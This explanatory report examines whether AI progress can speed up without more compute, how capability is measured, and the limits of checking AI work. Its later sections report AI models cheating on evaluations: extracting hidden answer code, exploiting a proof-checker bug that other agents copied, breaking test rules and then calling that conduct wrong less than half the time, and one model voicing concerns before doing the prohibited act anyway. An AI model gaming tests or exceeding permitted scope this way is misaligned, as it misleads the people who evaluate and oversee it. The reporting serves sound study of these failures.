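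In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain from better algorithms depends on scale. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the best-known innovations from those years on small models, they found less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that all the others added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage increases with scale. Cunningham and colleagues report the result as yearly rates for initial training, with algorithms improving about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models and 1.5-fold at small scale.

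If compute stopped growing, developers would lose the extra efficiency that new methods gain at larger scales. Tom Davidson of Forethought agrees, though he thinks a software intelligence explosion is a serious possibility. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. To see the gain with frozen compute, the company has to test the new methods at the 2025 scale, where they might be only 2.5 times as efficient.

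Davidson considers this correction small, because he guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. The correction matters more if r is close to the threshold. In his example, it lowers r by about a quarter, for instance from 1.2 to 0.9. He wants companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then help only until their quality catches up with the available compute. If compute stopped growing, progress would stop altogether at that point, even if researchers kept inventing better algorithms. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. With a fixed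 stock of chips, developers would have reason to look for methods that suit it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had to economise on computing power because American export controls limited its access to the best chips. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a weakened version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on full H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek used less because it had better algorithms, but Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the innovations that helped most work best at scale. DeepSeek could exploit them because its training runs, though small by American standards, were still very large.

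Researchers can invent such methods without many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. FlashAttention, a faster way to run a transformer's central calculation, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations to develop, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶. About half the innovations could each have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

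Proving that these ideas work is harder, because some help much more at large scale than at small scale. In Davidson's invented example, the mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher who could test it only at the smaller size would see a 10 per cent gain and might well drop the idea. James Tillman and Davidson discuss this difficulty for automated researchers in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). The problem would be worse for AI agents that give up on hypotheses after a few weak results, as some did in tests of AI as a researcher. Researchers can partly get round the problem by running an experiment at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend.

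### What forecasts show when compute slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, makes the most pessimistic forecast. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper assumes that algorithmic progress itself comes from investment in compute, and derives that the growth rate of time horizons must be proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons, and if compute stops growing, they stop too. Using OpenAI's projections for its own compute, the paper forecasts that the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time would reach one month seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

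That conclusion follows from assuming that AI does not speed up its own development. The assumption fitted the period studied, when AI contributed little to AI research, but it fits 2026 less well. Compute, staff and spending also all rose together, so the steady historical trends can't show which of them was responsible for progress.

Cunningham and colleagues allow AI to contribute to research and ask how strong its contribution must be for progress to accelerate without more compute or people. They estimate that each additional point on Epoch's ability index requires about 15 per cent more effective compute. Since r is about 1, the next improvement in algorithms also takes about 15 per cent more research effort. AI can sustain the pace by itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

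They then estimate what AI has contributed so far. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive in early 2026, when the best Claude models scored roughly 16 points more than the model that launched Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but even if it is right, productivity rose only about 9 per cent per point.

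Below the threshold, progress slows without stopping. If algorithms are improving threefold a year when compute and staff stop growing, and each point keeps adding 9 per cent to research productivity, the definition of r implies that efficiency takes about three and a half years to rise tenfold, about 13 years to rise a hundredfold, and nearly 40 years to rise a thousandfold. At 12 per cent per point, the thousandfold gain takes about 15 years. It takes the 6.3 years of the simple calculation only at 15 per cent, because that calculation tacitly assumed that AI would make up for all the earlier growth in people and compute.

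The 40-year figure is probably too pessimistic, because the contribution per point has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on one process and half on another, and AI eliminates almost all the compute the first process needs. The run then needs about half as much compute, and further gains must come from the second process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt.

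### Naam's case and the evidence from Anthropic

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues against such an explosion, estimating that AI's self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that developers have kept up the pace only by spending exponentially more, and that ever-better AI models may be necessary just to keep progress steady. As of September, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He still expects very fast progress, and says he could be wrong.

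How much stronger the loop needs to be depends heavily on the estimate of AI's usefulness, as the gap between Naam's figure and that of Cunningham and colleagues shows. With Cunningham and colleagues' figure, the loop needs to be less than twice as strong. OpenAI staff's answers implied that coding agents made them only about 1.7 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is about 3 per cent per point, and the loop would have to be nearly five times as strong.

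The best reply to Naam appeared six weeks later, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

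METR's figure is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, Naam's claim that there was no acceleration no longer holds for the company METR studied.

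The acceleration might not continue if computing power stopped growing. METR ruled out training compute, but research compute is a separate input. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is the substitution formula with p at zero and slightly unequal weights. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Once Tadepalli counted the growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration fell from 80 per cent to less than half.

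By the same formula, a fixed stock of chips would dampen the effect of better AI. If AI made research labour three times as productive, progress would speed up only about 1.8-fold with compute unchanged, but threefold if research compute also tripled. Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model told METR that the model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of all research labour and compute stayed fixed, progress would be nearly four times as fast, about double the acceleration METR measured. The employees may be overrating the model, and many of them had used it for only a few weeks or months of the year METR measured.

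METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from improving its models. But Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so its researchers had not yet had to work with a fixed supply of chips.

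## Does progress depend on being able to measure general capability?

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. It based this estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. If those scores are misleading, forecasters get the speed of progress wrong, and developers may use their compute for the wrong research.

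People use some scores to judge how capable a system is, and others to train it, with a program rewarding the model for scoring well. A score that people read can be rough and still useful, because they can weigh it against other evidence. A training signal has to be much more reliable, because the model learns whatever earns the reward, and a bad signal can prevent it from acquiring an ability at all. A bad score that people read can delay superintelligence only by leading them to make worse decisions.

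### Why general capability is hard to measure

General capability covers a vast range of tasks, and a test samples only a few of them. In January 2026, METR enlarged its main set of software tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. If a model completed half of those 31 long tasks, its true success rate on such work might be anywhere from about 32 to 68 per cent, because the 31 are only a sample of the long tasks METR could have written. More tasks would narrow that range, but the set would still cover little besides software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

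Scores also lack a natural unit. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that graphs of AI progress have no good "y-axis". A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but a point on a test can stand for a large or small gain in ability. If one person answers six maths questions out of ten and another answers four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would call that person 50 per cent better. The scores can rank the two people without measuring the gap in their ability. The value of a point also varies with the task. An autopilot is useless until it is almost perfect, while a system that made scientific breakthroughs in one attempt out of fifty would be extremely valuable.

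Results also depend on the software around the model, which gives it tools and decides what information it carries from one step to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on a test from the ARC family, which consists of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and 38.3 per cent when the software handled its working memory differently. A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up more than the model's ability.

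In 2007, Marcus Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg defined an intelligence score that avoids all three difficulties in theory. It covers every computable environment on an exact scale, and Hutter's ideal agent AIXI maximises it, but nobody can compute the score.

Even this score depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. The length of an environment's shortest program determines its weight, and that length varies between languages. If one language needs 10 bits for environment P and 12 for environment Q, P counts four times as much as Q. If another language reverses those lengths, Q counts four times as much as P. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any strategy a computer can follow scores close to the maximum for some choice of language. An exact definition therefore does not settle which abilities should count most.

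### How quickly tests run out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, when the best score was about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

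Somebody then has to write a harder test, and its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody can predict how the models of 2035 will score, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough to challenge them.

METR tried to solve this problem by measuring every task by the time a person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it more fully. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The model's time horizon is the task length at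 which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
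| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), except for the last row, which The Decoder reported. To find the 50 per cent point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little evidence to set an upper limit on the estimate. METR described the Mythos result as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

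The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the ceiling exists only because METR requires a success rate of 50 per cent. At 80 or 95 per cent, he argued, its tasks would still separate the best models. He is right, and reliability matters a great deal in practice, but models would eventually reach the ceiling under a stricter standard too. METR also says that measuring at 99 per cent would require many more tasks and make the results much more sensitive to faulty ones.

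Near the ceiling, the time horizon also depends heavily on how METR scores a few attempts. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. In March, METR had found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed older models' horizons less.

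Harder tasks are expensive to make. METR has assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled human work on AI research. At that rate, a task that takes a month of 160 hours costs $24,000 per attempt. Having three people attempt each of thirty such tasks would cost about $2.2 million, and doing the same with thirty year-long tasks would cost about $27 million. The people would also need a year to finish, and several new generations of models would appear in that time. A direct test of superintelligence on DeepMind's definition would cost far more and take longer, because it would require hiring tens of thousands of experts for ten years as the comparison group.

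METR has accepted some of these drawbacks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which it had to estimate how long people would take. Models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers therefore cannot yet rely on AI systems to write the tests needed to measure the next generation.

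### Are hours a good unit?

A model that can do eight-hour tasks isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that can do four-hour tasks, even though hours look like a natural unit that other scores lack. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5, which METR put at 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 719, would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On METR's raw score, the share of tasks completed, the same step is only about eight percentage points.

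Lewis attributes the difference to the time people need for a task, which rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability produce exponential gains in the time horizon. On this view, completing about 14 more of METR's 228 tasks doubles the horizon. The human times also depend on who does the tasks. METR's own engineers did some tasks from their daily work about ten times as fast as the contractors did.

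William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models with longer horizons are almost certainly better at this kind of work, but the shape of the curve is weak evidence about whether AI is improving steadily or ever faster.

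### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI takes a different approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places many benchmarks on a single scale. The method comes from intelligence testing and rests on one equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Models one, two and three units above that score 73, 88 and 95 per cent. Epoch finds the values that best fit a large table of scores. A score of 95 per cent on an easy test and 27 per cent on a hard one, by the same model, implies that the hard test is four units more difficult. The index can therefore continue after any one benchmark saturates, as long as some models have taken both old and new tests.

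The equation determines the distances between models' scores, and Epoch chose it by convention. Lewis notes that other curves fit the data about as well. The scale is also conventional. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, whereas an earlier version put GPT-5 at 2.7. The estimates are rough as well, because they draw on only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and many of the models have been tested on few of the same benchmarks. Epoch gives the original GPT-4 a score of 125.8, with a range from 114.6 to 132.7. That range spans about 18 points, while a tenfold increase in effective compute goes with about 15.

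Researchers disagree about whether a single scale is appropriate. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that one group found a single general ability behind language models' scores, another found three, and Epoch found two when it used a different method. The answers differ partly because the researchers studied different sets of models.

The choice of benchmarks may even create apparent accelerations. Epoch found that the best ECI score began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40 per cent faster that October. But developers released their first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at about the same time as researchers released many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculated that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones.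 METR's original set also joined short, simple tasks to longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. Steady improvement could therefore look like an acceleration on both measures, because the tests had shifted towards what the new models did best. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit the data equally well.

### Definitions as scorecards

Another remedy is to decide beforehand which abilities count. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The abilities come from a leading theory of human intelligence, and each counts for 10 per cent of the score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. An average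 over existing benchmarks could hide that gap, because few of them test this ability.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also lists ten abilities, among them attention, social understanding and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. It proposes comparing each system with a representative sample of adults and reporting a separate result for every ability. This avoids having to weight the abilities, but it leaves no way to rank two systems when each is better at some of them.

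A small invented example shows how much the weights matter:

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | 90 | 60 |
| Knowledge and writing | 70 | 70 |
| Learning from experience | 20 | 60 |
| Average with equal weights | 60 | 63 |
| Average with half the weight on mathematics and programming | 67.5 | 62.5 |

Equal weights are reasonable if general ability means being good at everything, and they put System B ahead. Someone mainly interested in how much a system could help with AI research might reasonably give half the weight to mathematics and programming, which puts System A ahead. The weights also affect how fast progress appears. If the next version of System A gains ten points in mathematics and programming, its average rises by 3.3 points with equal weights and by 5 with the other set.

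Both scorecards compare AI with people, so they work best up to human level. A system that matched a well-educated adult in all ten abilities would get full marks on the scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues, and so would a superintelligence. A comparison with a sample of adults also stops being informative once a system outperforms everyone in the sample. These definitions can help people recognise AGI, but they do not measure how far a system has gone beyond it.

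### Do bad measurements slow developers?

There is a reasonable case that progress depends on measuring general capability. Developers train models to do well on whatever they can test, and companies compete over the results. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to outdo each other's time horizons. If the tests favour tidy tasks, research effort goes into those, and abilities such as judgement get less attention. This may explain Sutskever's example of a model that keeps exchanging one bug for another.

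Noisy tests also make it harder to choose between research directions. A new method might raise a model's success rate from 50 to 52 per cent. If the developer tested the old and new models on separate samples of tasks, each sample would need about 5,000 tasks to distinguish that gain from luck. With 228 tasks in each sample, the developer could detect only gains of about nine points or more. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed, but many improvements are small, so developers will still mistake some good methods for failures.

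One argument that progress does not depend on measuring general capability is that developers kept producing much better models while one benchmark after another saturated. METR's inability to measure Mythos Preview properly did not stop Anthropic from building it, and the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 happened despite saturated tests.

Developers can manage because they usually need less from a measurement than forecasters do. To choose between two versions of a model, a developer only needs to know which is better, and Lewis accepts that test scores rank models fairly well. When a better method takes more compute to run, the developer also needs to know how large the gain is, but can express it as a saving in compute. That is a true ratio, though it describes efficiency rather than ability. Developers can also measure precisely how well a model predicts text, though the recent versions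 of Claude Sonnet showed that this alone is no longer enough.

How much people use and value AI can be measured without a benchmark. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would rather have lost 30 per cent of the team's compute than gone without coding agents for three months. Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure of AI because what people will pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, even if it doesn't show how much more capable the model is. But these signals are late and imprecise. In METR's studies, AI made programmers about 20 per cent slower at first and about 20 per cent faster later, while time horizons rose from about one hour to five.

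The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt at a money-based test, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement for the same cost. Below it, the agent is better value. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 on each one per cent gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. Six AI models had horizons between zero and $3,300. Dollars are a familiar unit, and the test does not saturate at 100 per cent, but METR stresses that its figure for human costs is very uncertain, and the result covers only one kind of work.

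If bad measurement does slow developers, it delays progress but doesn't stop it. Based on figures from Genewein and colleagues, if misleading tests wasted a third of all research effort and so cut the growth of algorithmic efficiency by a third, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take about 3.4 years instead of 2.9. This probably overstates the delay, because past growth rates already include the effort that developers wasted on bad tests. Measurement would add a new delay only if it got worse, which could happen as models take on more work that nobody can score automatically.

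### Forecasts and safety decisions

Poor measurement does more harm to forecasting, which depends on how far apart capability levels are, not just on which is higher. Suppose the rough milestone is a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. A horizon of 16 hours has to double seven times to reach it. That takes about two years and four months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about four years if it doubles every seven, as METR first estimated in 2025. The date also depends on the starting point. With four-month doubling, using 270 hours instead of 11.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon brings the date forward by about a year and a half, and the two figures differ only in how METR treats cheating.

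Safety decisions often depend on whether a system has crossed a line, so a measurement error can change the decision. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Its own measurement had failed, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An outside evaluator is a much weaker check on a developer when it has to use the developer's figures.

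Anthropic faces a similar difficulty with its own rule. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026, it said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. METR's best guess for October was twice the earlier speed, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that speed.

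If the figure is 1.3, Anthropic is still some way from the line, and if it is 3, the company passed it months ago. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has already crossed. The public also sees less of the evidence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, somebody who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. He says only the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because it could help competitors. Publishing it might not settle the question, because METR wrote that much of it has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to combine it.

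## Can AI learn abilities that people can neither demonstrate nor check?

An inaccurate score in training changes what a model learns to do. This risk grows as models approach the limits of human ability, because developers have relied on people to demonstrate good work and recognise it.

### Demonstrations and scores

A model learns from a demonstration by learning to predict it. Early in training, the demonstrations are books, web pages and programs that people have written. Later, developers pay experts to work through problems step by step. OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from, as Tom Davidson recounts in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

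In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a task many times. A program or a person scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to know how to do the task, as long as a person or program can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

People reach the limit of what they can demonstrate before the limit of what they can check. A model can outdo any single expert by combining what thousands of them know, but no expert can demonstrate work that is better than the best human work. Demonstrations also leave out much of what experts do. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) uses its title as a name for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as awareness of one's own thinking, switching between approaches, and understanding other people's feelings. A recording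 of a surgeon shows each cut but not the doubts that made the surgeon pause. Mineault and colleagues think this missing information explains why AI abilities are so uneven, and they present evidence that AI benchmarks concentrate on abilities that models have already mastered. If they are right, demonstrations can be insufficient for teaching AI even abilities that every adult has.

The AI then has to learn more from scores on its own attempts, and people can't supply enough of those either. If an expert charges $150 an hour and needs an hour to judge each attempt, judging a million attempts costs $150 million and takes about 500 working years. If the attempts are above human level, the expert may not be able to judge them at all.

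### The Evaluation Problem

Genewein and colleagues call this difficulty the Evaluation Problem. Training a system towards superintelligence would require a scoring method that covers general ability, because a model rewarded on a few isolated tasks improves mainly at those. The method would also have to be fast enough to score vast numbers of attempts and remain valid where there are no human answers to compare with. Nobody has such a method, and Genewein and colleagues consider its absence one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement.

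Without better scoring, a model might learn everything the score can detect and then level off, as happens when a benchmark is saturated. Or its score might keep rising because it gets better at exploiting flaws in the scoring rather than at the intended task.

A case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), described by Genewein and colleagues, shows the second failure in a group of agents. The experimenters set up a simulated conference and asked the agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. When the problems became too difficult, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the conference organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish anyone. Paglieri and colleagues think these objectors could have contained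 the cheating if they had been able to impose sanctions or call in the experimenters.

### Where checking is cheap

Mathematics and programming come closest to having the scoring that Genewein and colleagues want. A proof checker can verify a proof that no person yet fully understands, as the Lean and Mathlib communities showed when they certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Programmers can run software against a set of tests in seconds. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article on an AI news site, developers can have AI systems produce many mathematical problems with answers, discard those that fail the check, and train the next model on the rest.

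Weather forecasts are easy to check in a different way, because people can score them against the weather that follows. People do not need to forecast well to do this, so the score stays valid however good the system becomes.

But even in these fields, the checks cover only part of the work. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement was worth proving. Software tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, and a program can pass them all and still be impossible to maintain.

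Most other work has no such check. A business plan, a legal strategy or a research programme may look good to an expert and fail years later. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, and so overstate how close that automation is. Their evidence includes the two AI-written research papers that expert reviewers rejected in the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and others.

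### The test of paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is a good test of how well AI does work that has no automatic check. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). They include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Human judges compare the AI system's work with what the paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

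| Published | AI system | Share of projects at professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5 originally scored 16.1 per cent because American export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects.

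The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so AI systems are improving quickly at work that no program can grade. Part of the rise came from a better set-up, which is a legitimate way to improve. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July a second AI agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

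This counts against a chasm that depends only on whether a program can check the result. So does *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks from a wide range of occupations. It found that AI mostly improves continuously and broadly, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. However, the study covered only tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which leaves out some of the most open-ended work.

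Other tests still show a large gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they use for human staff. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer and older models, including the two that led Epoch's index of general ability, met the standard for an employee.

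Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the gap. In *Import AI 464*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer tasks that a program can mark. Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6 per cent of them and earned 54.8 per cent with partial credit. On the earlier version, whose median task took a person two minutes, the best scores rose from about 30 to 75 per cent in roughly a year.

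The freelance projects are also only moderately open-ended. A judge can quickly compare a finished ring design or floor plan with the professional's version, but nobody can quickly judge a research programme whose value will only be clear in five years. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the claim by Kapoor and colleagues: AI is catching up quickly on work whose quality people can recognise on sight, and the chasm is likely to last longest on work that even experts can't judge until later.

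### When an AI system is the judge

Hiring people to judge millions of attempts is too expensive, so an obvious alternative is to train an AI system to judge them. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for the Remote Labor Index that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. It adjusted the judge until its verdicts matched people's overall pass rate on four earlier models, and then tried it on two newer ones:

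| Model | People's pass rate | AI judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, which would be enough for some comparisons, but its verdicts would have been a poor basis for training. Even if it had accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, about two thirds of the projects it passed would have been ones that people rejected. Using its verdicts as rewards would mostly have trained the model to produce work that merely looked good.

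In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software. Current AI systems do this kind of task badly, so an AI judge has the same weaknesses as the systems it judges.

### Reward hacking

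Reward hacking follows from any gap between what a score rewards and what the developer wants. Suppose a program gives full marks to any code that passes ten tests. A model can earn full marks with code that solves the problem or with code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. If the model finds the second solution more often, training makes it more common still.

Models also exploit information that the test designers did not mean to provide. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this "solution contamination" and gives the example of agents solving programming problems with information that would not be available in the real situation. The British government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, counting any action that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. All five leading models cheated without being prompted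 to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the testers asked the models about it afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

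Gray Swan, a security company, published cheating rates for many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

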